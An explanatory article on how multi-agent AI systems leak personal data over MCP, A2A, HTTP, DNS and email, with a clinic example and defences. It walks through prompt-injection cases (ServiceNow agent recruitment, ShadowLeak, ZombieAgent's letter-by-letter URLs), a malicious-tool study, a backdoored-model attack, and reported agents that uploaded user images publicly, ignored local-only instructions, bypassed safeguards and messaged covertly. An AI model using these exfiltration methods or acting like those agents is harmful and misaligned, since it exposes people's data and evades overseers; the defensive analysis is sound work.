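# Data exfiltration by multi-agent AI systems over network protocols, and when to restrict their network tools

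## How agents reach personal data and the network

Data exfiltration is the transfer of data to an unauthorised party outside a system. Security teams have long associated it with malware and stolen passwords, but AI agents can also cause it. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses tool calls and reads their results. Organisations now connect agents to mailboxes, customer databases and medical records, and often also give them a web browser and the ability to send email. An agent with both kinds of access can read a person's data and send it to the wrong place, either because an attacker has tricked it or because it misjudges what its task allows.

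In a multi-agent system, several agents split a task and pass information through messages, files or shared memory. One agent may read personal records while another controls the browser. This separation is less safe than it looks, because the first agent can send anything it reads to the second in a message. Cutting off all network access would stop the leak but also prevent much of the useful work. Designers therefore have to decide when to remove network tools, from which agents, and on what terms to restore them.

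### The agent loop and the gate

A language model on its own only produces text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how such a model can suggest opening a calendar or sending an email, but the user has to do it, and the model guesses at whatever it cannot see. Tools let the model act without the user carrying out each step. A surrounding program gives the model the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it takes. The model returns either a final reply or a structured request that names a tool and fills in its parameters. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text the model works from. The model then either replies or requests another tool.

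Data an agent reads usually stays in its context for the rest of the session, so an address returned by the third tool call can appear as a parameter in the tenth. The model reaches the network only by writing requests that ordinary code carries out. A defender can add a gate between the two, which is ordinary code outside the model that checks each tool call and can refuse it. The gate's rules stay the same even if text on a web page changes what the model requests.

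*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys research on checking agents' tool calls. One system, Progent, tests each call against policy conditions and requires approval before its policy can widen. Another, ToolFence, also checks where sensitive values in a call came from. Such systems can only examine calls that pass through them, and a single call may set off further effects inside a tool or at an outside service. Some of the surveyed systems therefore work at a lower level, for instance by intercepting a browser's HTTP requests.

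From here on, "network tool" means any tool whose use causes a request or message to leave the system. This includes tools that only fetch pages, because a page request is itself a message to whoever runs the site.

### Delegation, and the protocols that carry it

Commonly, a coordinator agent splits the user's goal among other agents, each of which may have its own identity and credentials. Each hand-over requires a decision about permission. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records, has another agent review the draft and delivers the result to a named recipient. The assistant needs one permission to read the records and another to share the draft with the reviewer. If it uses a hosted service to process the records, it discloses them to that service, and the final delivery releases them outside the organisation. Each of these steps needs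 its own permission, because being allowed to read a document does not authorise an agent to transmit it.

Two open standards carry much of this traffic. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out three components:

- The host is the application around the model. It keeps the full conversation, handles the user's authorisation decisions and enforces security policy.
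- Clients run inside the host, and each one talks to exactly one server.
- Servers offer tools and data, such as a patient database or a mail service. A server can run on the same machine or somewhere across the internet.

An MCP client sends the name of a tool and its parameters, and the server returns a result, which may include text, images, audio or links to further material. When the server is remote, any call to it is egress (traffic that leaves the system for an outside network), even if the tool is a calculator. Real deployments also involve authorisation servers and the databases, cloud services and internal systems behind the MCP servers, sometimes across several organisations (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*).

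The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is designed to give each server only the information it needs, without exposing the whole conversation or other servers to it. This protects privacy but limits where tools can be restricted partway through a task. The mail server cannot detect that the records server has just returned a patient's file. The tools page of the MCP specification also forbids a server to change its list of tools as a side effect of other requests on the same connection, though the list may vary with the credentials that a request presents. A rule such as "no email to strangers once the agent has read a record" therefore has to be enforced in the host, the only one of the three components with access to both events, or in a gate beside it.

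The specification is designed to let the model choose which calls to make. It recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that clients show users the inputs before sending them, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". Applications are not required to follow these recommendations, so a defender cannot assume that a given one does.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, handles communication between agents (Surapaneni, Jha and colleagues, 2025, *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*). The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents. In its example, a customer describes a rattling noise to a car repair shop manager's agent over A2A. A mechanic agent reads the car's error codes from a diagnostic scanner over MCP, then asks a parts supplier's agent over A2A whether a part is in stock. That last message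 goes to another company, so delegating to an agent can also send data outside the organization.

The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, lists four objects that A2A standardises. An Agent Card describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A Task is a unit of work with a state and a history. A Message carries text, raw bytes, a web address or structured data, and an Artifact is what the task produced. Tasks, Messages and Artifacts can all carry personal data. The protocol treats the agent at the other end as opaque, meaning that its tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden. An agent that hands over a patient's record therefore cannot establish from the protocol alone whether the recipient has network tools.

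### HTTP, DNS and SMTP

An application-layer protocol is a set of rules for the messages that two programs exchange, such as a browser and a web server, or two mail servers. Lower layers move the packets between machines without interpreting the messages. MCP and A2A are application-layer protocols, and a remote MCP server typically receives its messages over HTTP. Three older application-layer protocols can each carry data out of a system.

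HTTP (Hypertext Transfer Protocol) carries requests from a client to a web server and returns the replies. The client supplies everything in a request, which consists of an address, some headers and sometimes a body, so even a request to read a page sends text to the site.

DNS (Domain Name System) translates a domain name, such as a hospital website's, into the numerical address that machines use. The lookup usually happens before any HTTP request, and the name may travel through intermediate servers to one that the domain's owner controls.

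SMTP (Simple Mail Transfer Protocol) carries email from the sender's system to a mail server, and then to the recipient's mail server. The sender chooses the recipients, text and attachments.

### Personal data, exposure and exfiltration

Article 4 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if someone can identify them directly or indirectly, for example by a name, an identification number, location data or factors specific to their health or social identity.

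The preferred American term for personal data is "personally identifiable information", or PII. *Guide to Protecting the Confidentiality of Personally Identifiable Information (PII)* (McCallister, Grance and Scarfone, 2010), the standard guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts a definition that covers both information that can distinguish or trace someone's identity, such as a name, social security number or fingerprint, and anything else "linked or linkable" to a person, for example details of their health, schooling, finances or job. Here "personal data" and "PII" both mean information that identifies a person or can be linked to one.

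Automated controls have trouble identifying personal data mostly because the definition includes "linkable" information. A drug name is personal data when it appears in a patient's record, but not when it appears in a textbook. If an agent copies the drug name from the record into a search query without the patient's name, it is still personal data for the clinic, but a filter that looks for names and numbers will probably pass the query.

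It is less clear whether the query is personal data for the website that receives it. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) summarises the EU Court of Justice's ruling in EDPS v SRB as holding that the same data may be personal for one organisation but not for an independent recipient with no means reasonably likely to identify the individual. In October 2026 the Council of the EU agreed a negotiating position that would keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add an article along these lines for pseudonymised data. A clinic would be unwise to rely on this distinction when designing controls for its agents, because it seldom knows what other information the website's operator can link to the query.

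Not all personal data needs the same protection. McCallister and colleagues note that an organisation's public phone directory needs no confidentiality. A control triggered by every name would also be triggered by that directory. They also compare two lists with identical fields, one of newsletter subscribers and one of undercover police officers, and note that a leak of the second would do far more harm.

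Personal data is exposed when it is somewhere inside the system where the task does not need it. If a coordinator pastes a whole patient record into a message to an agent that only has to look up opening hours, the record is exposed, even though it has not left the system. Exposure becomes exfiltration when the data reaches an outside party who is not entitled to it. Many security texts reserve "exfiltration" for theft, but here it also covers accidents, as in MCP's own phrase. Exposure is worth addressing early because it is easy to prevent and because an agent with a network tool can turn it into exfiltration with one careless call. The NIST guidance to limit the use and retention of PII to what is strictly necessary applies to an agent's context as much as to a database.

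### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text in material an agent reads that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. The attacker needs no password and may only have to publish a web page or send an email that the agent will later open. The attack works because a language model receives the user's request and the fetched page together as text, and cannot reliably tell instructions from text it was only supposed to read. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that, for this reason, developers may never fully fix the problem, and advised them to focus on limiting the damage.

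Computer security had a name for this pattern long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that has authority and is misled by someone who lacks it. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* introduced the term with a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory and let it write files there to record usage statistics. The same directory held the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no right to write to that file but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

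Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, its home directory and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify which to use for a given file. He rejected having the compiler check for forbidden names, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there were legitimate. The rules for opening a file had already grown to fourteen "and"s and "or"s, and every new clause either created a security hole or broke a legitimate program. He proposed using capabilities instead. A capability is a token that designates one file and carries permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user without rights to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

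An agent under prompt injection is in much the same position, with authority from its user and suggestions from whoever wrote the page. It is worse off in one respect, because it receives requests and reading matter through the same channel, whereas Tymshare's user supplied the file name through the channel meant for it. Zhou and Zhang say that information an agent finds may inform its decisions but must not grant authority. For example, an agent may find an address on a hospital's website, but that does not authorise it to send a patient's record there.

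### The clinic's referral

The rest of the discussion uses one example. A clinic wants to refer a patient to a hospital for a procedure and gives the job, which has five steps, to four agents. A coordinator plans and delegates. A records agent can read patient files but has no network tools. A web agent can search and fetch pages but cannot open the files, and a mail agent can send email.

| Step | Agent that acts | Personal data that has to leave the clinic |
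|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the hospital's opening hours online | Web agent | None |
| 2. Read the patient's record | Records agent | None |
| 3. Check online whether a drug in the record interferes with the procedure | Web agent | The drug and the procedure, in the query |
| 4. Email the referral to the hospital | Mail agent | The patient's identity and the relevant medical details |
| 5. Report to staff | Coordinator | None |

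This system can both open a patient's file and communicate externally, even though no single agent can do both, because the coordinator passes results from one agent to the next. The coordinator needs the drug name from the records agent to instruct the web agent, and most of the referral's content to instruct the mail agent.

Suppose the page that the web agent opens in step 1 contains a planted instruction to forward patient details to an outside address. The web agent has no patient details yet, but if it copies the instruction into its reply, the text can stay in the coordinator's context until step 2 adds the patient's record. A rule that shuts off the network only when an agent reads personal data would then take effect after the planted instruction had already entered the system. If the rule covers any personal data at all, it could also shut off the network before any agent has read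 the clinic's own data, because the hospital's page may well name a receptionist or a surgeon.

Blocking all network use after step 2 would protect the record, but the patient would not get a referral. For step 3, the clinic could send a query that contains only the drug and the procedure, or consult a drug database on its own machines. Step 4 has to send the patient's details because the hospital needs them for treatment, but the clinic can restrict the recipient and the content. In Hardy's terms, the mail agent would hold a capability to write to the hospital's referral desk instead of a general power to email anyone.

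## Threat models: who or what causes the leak

The planted instruction in step 1 of the clinic's referral is only one way a patient's record can leak. A threat model describes who or what might cause harm, what they control and what they can observe. Six causes of leaks matter for agents that read personal data, and one involves no attacker.

| Cause | What the adversary controls | What the adversary can observe | Defence that fails |
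|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider who plants text | A page, email or form entry that an agent will read | Only what reaches an address or record they can open | Access controls, because the agent acts with its user's rights |
| A malicious tool or server | The tool's description and the code behind it | Every parameter that an agent fills in | Filters for injected instructions, and any allowlist (a list of permitted destinations) that includes the server |
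| A backdoored model | The model's weights, and a server that receives the data | The requests that reach that server | Filters on incoming text, and quality tests before deployment |
| A compromised fellow agent | That agent's messages and tool calls | Everything that other agents send it | Limits on each agent's own tools |
| An authorised user | The request itself | Every reply | Login checks and injection filters |
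| No adversary | Nothing | Nothing, though strangers may find the data | Any defence that looks for signs of an attack |

### An outsider who plants text

An outside attacker usually cannot watch the conversation, and learns that the attack has worked only when data arrives somewhere they can see it. Blocking the route out therefore protects the data even if the model follows the planted text. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists more than a dozen products that such attacks had affected since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. He says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by blocking the route out. An organisation that combines tools from several suppliers has to find and block those routes itself.

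The route out need not involve the network. ServiceNow sells software that organisations use to handle IT requests, and its Now Assist platform lets AI agents work on the tickets. In 2025 Aaron Costello, who led research at the security company AppOmni, showed how text in one ticket could make an agent recruit another:

1. Costello created a user who could file tickets but could not read other people's. That user filed a ticket whose description contained instructions for any agent that read it.
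2. An administrator asked an agent that categorises tickets to process this one.
3. The planted text told the agent to copy in the contents of a ticket that the user had no right to open, and to find other agents if it could not do so alone. The categorising agent enlisted a second agent that can read and update records.
4. The second agent copied the protected text into the user's own ticket, where the user could read it.

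Now Assist agents normally run with the rights of whoever started the interaction, in this case the administrator. ServiceNow's access rules had kept the user out of the protected ticket, and its prompt injection protection was on throughout, but neither prevented the copying. The recruitment depended on default settings, which put agents deployed to the same channel on the same team and let them discover one another, often without the customer realising it.

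In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and, where the system could send email, to email record contents to an outside address. Restricting network tools would have stopped the emails but not the copying, because the copied text never left ServiceNow's database. Defenders therefore have to count tickets, shared folders, comment fields and any other place open to unauthorized readers as exfiltration routes.

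ServiceNow's security team told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and clarified this in its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming "because it isn't a bug in the AI". A vendor can patch a bug for everyone, but here each customer has to change its own settings. AppOmni recommends requiring human approval for tools that change records or send email, and putting agents with different jobs on separate teams. It also sells a product that monitors agents for this kind of attack. Its report shows that the attack is possible but gives no success rate.

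### A malicious tool or server

An agent chooses a tool largely by reading its name, description and list of parameters, all of which the tool's supplier writes. *Attractive Metadata Attack* (Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a supplier could exploit this without planting any instructions. The attacker publishes a tool on an open marketplace and has no access to the agent's internals or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The attacker uses a language model to draft descriptions, measures how often each draft leads a test agent to pick the tool over honest ones, and refines the most successful drafts. The final description is valid and contains no command for a filter to catch.

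The experiment covered ten simulated jobs, such as IT operations and portfolio management. Each agent had an invented user profile with 11 fields of personal data, including a name, address and phone number. Its system prompt prohibited disclosing this data. Mo and colleagues tried the attack on four models, first with an attacker who knew the agent's field of work and its tools, then with one who knew neither. The table gives the share of malicious tools that the agents called.

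| Model | Informed attacker | Uninformed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 95.6% | 83.1% |
| LLaMA-3.3 70B | 94.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 94.5% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 23.1% |

The paper's headline range of 81% to 95% covers only the informed attacker. An uninformed attacker did much worse against two of the models. But agents that called the tool nearly always supplied the personal data too. The paper's measure of leaked private content was always within two percentage points of the rate at which agents called the tool. Almost every field leaked, including some credit card numbers, though the models were somewhat more careful with those.

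Prompt-based defences did little against the informed attacker. A system-prompt rule telling the agent to reject suspicious tools lowered the call rate by less than seven percentage points. The rule did more against the uninformed attacker, roughly halving GPT-4o-mini's rate from 23% to 11%, so the paper goes too far in calling these defences "nearly useless". Connecting the tools through MCP left the informed attacker's success rate between 81% and 88%. This is unsurprising, since MCP standardises how a tool describes itself but does not check whether the description is true.

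All four models are old, so these rates may not hold for current ones, but the weakness in the defences does not depend on the model. Suppose the clinic's web agent uses an outside service to check drug interactions, and the service's description includes a request for the patient's name and date of birth "for accuracy". An allowlist lets the call through because the clinic has approved the service. The clinic needs a gate that also limits what each call may contain, in this case to the drug and the procedure.

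### A backdoored model

A backdoor is behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Backdoors especially endanger organisations that download a model and run it on their own machines, often to keep data private. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) built such an attack, called Back-Reveal. The attacker further trains an openly available model and offers it on a public platform such as Hugging Face as an assistant for some profession. The attacker also runs a server that poses as a search or documentation service.

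The triggers are ordinary words from that profession, up to five at a time, which can appear anywhere in a question. In the medical version, the name of a dementia drug is enough. When a user's question contains the trigger, the model looks up what the system has stored about that user, such as their name, location and contact details. It then sends this to the attacker's server in a request that resembles a routine search, and answers the question helpfully.

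Zhang and Pei trained the backdoor into three models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters and tested them with invented user data:

- The models read the stored data and sent it out in at least 94% of the conversations that contained a trigger, and in nearly 99% with the longest triggers.
- On general questions, one-word triggers set off the backdoor at most 1.2% of the time, and longer ones at most 0.3%.
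- Scores on MT-Bench, a standard test of conversation quality, fell by less than 1%.

A clinic that tried out such a model on typical tasks before deploying it would probably notice nothing wrong.

The attacker's server can also use its replies to draw out more information. For example, a reply might mention that network speeds vary by provider and region to get the model to ask the user about both. Zhang and Pei tested whether such replies would get past software that ranks search results by relevance and two products that screen them for injected instructions, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. Of the replies containing an explicit instruction, 40% got past the ranking and NeMo Guardrails, and 27% got past the ranking and LLM Guard. For replies that only hinted, the rates were 87% and 81%. Even a perfect filter on replies would not prevent the first theft, because the stored data has already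 left in the outgoing request.

The paper's figures for longer conversations are weaker evidence. Zhang and Pei estimate that a fully cooperative user would lose about 7.8 of ten profile fields over five turns, but they calculated this from the other rates rather than observing it. Their printed formula gives at most about 6.5. If each turn has only a one-in-four chance of keeping the conversation and the trigger going, their estimate drops to 0.8 fields.

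They propose limiting outgoing requests to approved hosts, inspecting the contents of those requests, checking where models come from, and separating the tools that read private memory from those that write to the network. They did not test any of these measures. Separating the tools would be hard to rely on in a multi-agent system that runs on one model, because every agent would have the same backdoor. An agent with access to private records could put the data in a message to an agent with web access, which could then send it out.

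### A compromised fellow agent

An adversary who controls one agent in a group can use it to reach the others. The adversary may have gained control through planted text that the agent read, a backdoored model, or a break-in at the partner company that owns the agent. Authentication does not prevent this, because a compromised agent still has valid credentials. The clinic's web agent cannot open patient files, but after reading a planted instruction it could tell the coordinator that it needs a patient's date of birth to complete a search. A coordinator that treats this as a routine request from a trusted agent will supply the date.

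The attacker in the ServiceNow case was a low-privileged human user. Both agents in Costello's main test were standard ServiceNow products that came under his influence only when one of them read the ticket. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* wrongly describes the case as malicious low-privileged agents recruiting more powerful ones. Vetting agents once, when they join the system, does not protect against this attack, because an agent that was trustworthy then may later read an attacker's instructions.

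Agents can also produce bad instructions without outside help. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), one covered the summaries an agent writes to continue a long task in a fresh context. OpenAI found 27 summaries in which an unreleased research model had inserted unrelated instructions, including some to disregard its normal constraints. If an agent passed such a summary to another agent, the second would receive an injected instruction that no attacker had written.

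In another of the reports, models used an internal software repository as a message board to exchange requests while looking for missing files. The designers had not intended them to communicate there. A control that checks only the official messages between agents would not have detected this traffic.

### An authorised user

An employee with a valid login can ask an agent for data they have no good reason to see, or tell it to send data somewhere it should not go. Injection filters don't help, because the instruction comes from the user. For example, a clinic receptionist might ask the coordinator agent to email a neighbour's test results to a private address. If the agents have wider access than the receptionist, the receptionist can use them to read files that the clinic's software would block.

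By default, Now Assist runs each agent with its user's rights. This would stop the receptionist from using the agents' wider access, but in Costello's attack it gave the planted text the administrator's rights. A system that faces both threats needs to check who wrote the instruction as well as who started the task. Even then, some users who are entitled to read a record will misuse it, and only limits on recipients and quantities, or a later check of the logs, will catch them.

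### No adversary

The clearest recent example of a leak without an attacker comes from OpenAI. On 25 September 2026, the company disclosed that its agents had sent data from internal training and testing systems to outside websites, including images users had uploaded to ChatGPT. It found 53 cases of agents posting these images to public image-hosting sites at unlisted links. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, calls this the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data.

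The images came from accounts that allowed OpenAI to train on their data. Before training, OpenAI removes account details and runs a filter to remove names, contact details and account numbers, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*. It is unclear whether any personal data remained, and a photograph can identify someone without a name attached. OpenAI would not say whether the images showed real people, but three people familiar with its practices told Reuters that anonymised data may still carry personal details.

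Anonymisation also made the leak harder to deal with. OpenAI said it could not notify the affected users because its technical approach and privacy policy prevented it from linking the images back to them (PetaPixel, *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users*, 2026). The hosting sites had removed most, but not all, of the images by the time of the disclosure.

News reports of the disclosure do not explain why the agents posted the images. Two of OpenAI's other cases suggest how an ordinary task can lead to an upload. In one, a user asked for a list of large lakes, and the instructions called for a citation from the web. The agent had already worked out the right answer, but it uploaded its own file to the internet without asking the user so it could cite it. The file held only geographical data.

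The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports the other case, in which OpenAI had several agents complete a workbook together in April 2026 and told them to use only local files. When they struggled to share files, one agent uploaded the files to the public internet and sent the others a link. The agents were trying to finish the task. A system that splits work between agents needs to give them a reliable internal way to exchange files. It also needs to block file-hosting sites in code, because agents may disregard an instruction that gets in the way of their task.

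Honest mistakes only partly explain such behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI first treated the incident mainly as a cybersecurity breach, but Mills reports that it later concluded the incident was part of a broader pattern of models using misaligned strategies to accomplish difficult tasks. PetaPixel reports that the company also disclosed cases in which its models bypassed internal safeguards and connected to the live internet. *OpenAI Says AI Agents Leaked 53 ChatGPT User Images Online* (Pandey, 2026) mentions communication with an external chatbot. Network limits therefore have to withstand an agent that actively looks for a way round them, even when nobody has attacked the agent.

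All of these incidents took place inside an AI developer, mostly in training or testing, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents leak data in ordinary business use. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a research organisation that has investigated OpenAI's agents, told Mills it was "certainly plausible" that an enterprise user's instruction could lead an agent to reveal sensitive information, but he did not cite a case.

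### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two widely known rules are meant to identify dangerous agents by what they can do. Willison calls the first the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can easily trick an agent that combines all three into sending them the data. Removing any one prevents this, because the agent then has no private data to steal, no attacker's text to follow, or no way to send the data out. Willison distrusts products that claim to detect most prompt injections. By the standards of web security, a product that catches 95% of attacks is a failure, because an attacker can keep rephrasing until something works. He advises people who mix tools from different sources to avoid combining all three capabilities entirely.

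Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, is similar but leaves room for exceptions. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start afresh with an empty context, its actions should require human approval or another reliable form of supervision. The third property is broader than Willison's because it also covers changes inside the system. It therefore better fits the ServiceNow attack, in which the stolen text moved from one ticket to another.

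The exceptions matter for the clinic's referral, which requires private data, web pages and an outgoing email. A strict reading of the trifecta would forbid it, but the Rule of Two would allow it if a member of staff approved the email.

Both rules address prompt injection, and they work less well for the other causes. The April workbook leak needed only files and a way to upload them, so an agent in that position has two of Meta's three properties and would pass Meta's rule. An agent serving a dishonest employee would also pass, unless the organisation counts its own staff as a source of untrustworthy input. Back-Reveal's first theft needs no outside text, because the trigger is in the user's own question and the model itself is compromised. The rules cover a malicious tool only if the defender remembers to count the tool's description as untrusted content. For personal data, a defender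 should therefore treat the combination of private data and a way to send it out as dangerous, even if the agent has read no outside content.

The second weakness appears when a designer applies the rules to one agent at a time. None of the clinic's agents needs all three properties:

| Agent | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records agent | Yes | No | No |
| Web agent | No | Yes | Yes |
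| Mail agent | Yes, in the referral | No | Yes |
| Coordinator | Yes | Yes, in the web agent's replies | No |

Each row satisfies the Rule of Two, yet the system has all three properties because the coordinator passes text between the agents. The table is accurate only if messages stay within their intended limits. Once the coordinator forwards the web agent's text to the mail agent, the mail agent has all three properties too, even though its tools haven't changed.

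The designer therefore has to count the properties across all the agents connected by messages, files or shared memory. Counted this way, almost any useful group of agents will have all three, so the designer has to break some of the connections. The clinic could look up the opening hours in a separate session and pass on only the times, in a fixed format with no room for an instruction. That would keep the hospital's web page away from the patient's record, but it would not help with step 3, where the search has to name a drug from the record.

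## How data leaves through HTTP, DNS, email and tool calls

When the clinic's web agent looks up a drug interaction in step 3, the drug's name leaves the clinic in the URL the agent requests, even though the agent is only reading. Other channels work in much the same way, with text the agent writes or a choice it makes ending up where an outsider can read it. The channels differ in which part of the request carries the data, who receives it, and whether the defender has a record of it.

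### Web requests

An HTTP request can carry the most data in its body, such as a completed form or an uploaded document. A rule that lets an agent fetch pages but not submit forms blocks only data in the body. The agent can still send data in the headers, which carry settings and cookies, and in the URL, which often ends with search terms.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. An attacker who owns a site can therefore use its ordinary log to collect any data an agent includes in a requested address. The page doesn't have to exist, because servers normally log requests for missing pages too.

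The defender's records are often less complete than the attacker's. Most web traffic is encrypted, so a company firewall typically records the name of the site but not the rest of the address. The full address appears in the log of the agent's tool calls, if the host keeps one, or at a proxy that decrypts the traffic. If the agent runs on a supplier's servers, the company using it may have neither the log nor the proxy.

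*ShadowLeak*, a report by the security vendor Radware, describes an attack that exploited this gap. The attack targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour gathering material and can read a user's Gmail.

1. The attacker sends the victim an email with hidden text. The text tells an assistant to find an employee's name and home address in the mailbox and look them up on what appears to be a company website.
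2. The victim asks Deep Research to go through the day's emails.
3. The agent reads the planted email with the others and requests a page on the attacker's site. The page's address contains the employee's details.

The victim does not have to open the email, and nothing on screen reveals the leak. The request leaves from OpenAI's servers, so neither the employer's web gateway nor the monitoring software on the victim's computer records it.

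The agent refused Radware's early, plain requests to send the data, and in later attempts it sometimes opened the site but left out the personal details. It complied once the planted text told it to convert the details into another form first, supposedly to protect them. The software that carried out the request then received only a harmless-looking string. Radware reports a 100% success rate for this version but does not give the number of tests. Any filter that searches outgoing requests for names and street addresses can be bypassed in the same way, because the model can rewrite the data before the filter examines it.

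Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked it resolved on 3 September. Radware (2025) announced it on 18 September.

### Choosing among prepared addresses

OpenAI responded to attacks of this kind by barring ChatGPT from altering URLs, so it could open them only exactly as given. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this rule. The attacker's email supplied 37 complete URLs, one for each letter, each digit and the space, and the agent opened them one after another to spell out the data it had found. Each request represented only one character, but the site's owner could read the data from the order in which the requests arrived.

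Radware reported this on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* covered the findings when Radware published them on 8 January 2026.

A short calculation gives the most that such a channel can carry. Suppose an agent makes *N* requests, and each is one of *M* possibilities that the recipient can tell apart. There are *M*^*N* possible sequences, so the recipient can distinguish at most *M*^*N* different messages. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely answers, and *k* bits distinguish 2^*k* messages. The requests together therefore carry at most

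log₂(*M*^*N*) = *N* log₂ *M* bits.

A nine-digit number, such as a US social security number, has a billion possible values, or about 30 bits. A request to one of 37 addresses carries about 5.2 bits, so six requests carry about 31 bits, enough for the whole number. Radware's method would take nine requests because it sends one digit at a time and so uses only ten of the 37 addresses.

The table gives the smallest number of requests that could carry three kinds of personal data.

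| Data | Bits | 2 possible requests | 37 possible requests | 1,000 possible requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient has a given disease | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A date of birth within one century | 15.2 | 16 | 3 | 2 |
| A nine-digit number | 29.9 | 30 | 6 | 3 |

A thousand possibilities could be the pages of one website. Approving each page individually would not lower the capacity, because the agent conveys information by its choice of page. *M* also has to include everything else the recipient can observe, such as headers and arrival time. If the agent can choose to make no request, that is one more possibility.

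Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* suggests caching pages for a few minutes, or stopping the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. It says some leakage would remain. That is probably a lot, because an agent that never repeats an address can still open six out of 37 in about 1.67 billion different sequences (37 × 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32), which is more than the number of nine-digit numbers. The attacker can also supply more addresses. Radware did this to keep the characters in order, using a separate set of addresses for each position in the text, so its agent never needed to open the same address twice.

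The same report describes how OpenAI tried to separate ChatGPT's memory, which lasts from one chat to the next, from its connectors to services such as Gmail. A chat that had used a connector could not then use memory, but it could still read memory first and use a connector afterwards. Radware used a shared file to plant instructions in memory that made ChatGPT leak data before answering each later message, even in new chats. Designers who forbid a combination of two tools need to forbid it in both orders.

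### Images, links and previews

An agent with no network tool can still cause a network request by writing something that another program loads. Many chat applications display replies written in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, and fetch images from the addresses given in the reply. In an attack Willison calls Markdown exfiltration, the attacker tricks the model into including an image whose address contains private data. A gate on tool calls can't block this, because the agent only writes a reply.

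This leak is easier to contain than ShadowLeak because the request comes from the user's own device, where the employer's controls may apply, and because chat applications can restrict images to trusted sites. Radware says OpenAI restricted images this way, but Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses that Deep Research could open directly.

A link preview can leak data without anyone clicking the link. *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) describes how Slack and Discord fetch any link posted in a chat to show its title and a picture. PromptArmor, which tests combinations of agents and chat applications, points out that a preview makes the same kind of request as a click, so the data leaves as soon as the agent replies. It lists the agent OpenClaw as exposed by default when used through Telegram. The chat company's servers usually fetch the page,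 in which case the request bypasses both the agent's gate and the organisation's firewall. Applications that post to Slack can turn off previews for their own messages.

The clinic's coordinator has no network tools, but it reports to staff in step 5. If the report goes to a chat channel with link previews switched on, the coordinator can still send part of the patient's record to any website by putting it in a link.

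OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard covers several of these routes. It is designed to detect when a request would send a third party information that the assistant learned in the conversation. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to try another way. OpenAI applies it to page visits and searches in Deep Research and to page visits in its Atlas browser. The approach is sound in principle, but the safeguard has to recognise the information, which is hard when the agent reveals it only by which of several prepared addresses it visits. Anthropic also designed Claude's page-fetching tool to avoid exfiltration, and Willison admired the design, but Ayush Paul found a hole in it in 2026.

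### DNS lookups

A program sends each DNS lookup to a resolver, a server that finds the answer for it. If the resolver does not already have the answer, it passes the question along until it reaches a name server run by the domain's owner. The program can put text of its choice in the first part of the name it looks up, and the owner's name server can log that text.

Data can leave through DNS even where a firewall blocks every direct connection to the internet, because the program contacts only its own resolver, which forwards the query. Each part of a domain name can hold up to 63 characters. Using letters, digits and hyphens, those characters can encode over 300 bits, enough for several nine-digit numbers in one lookup, though longer documents need many lookups.

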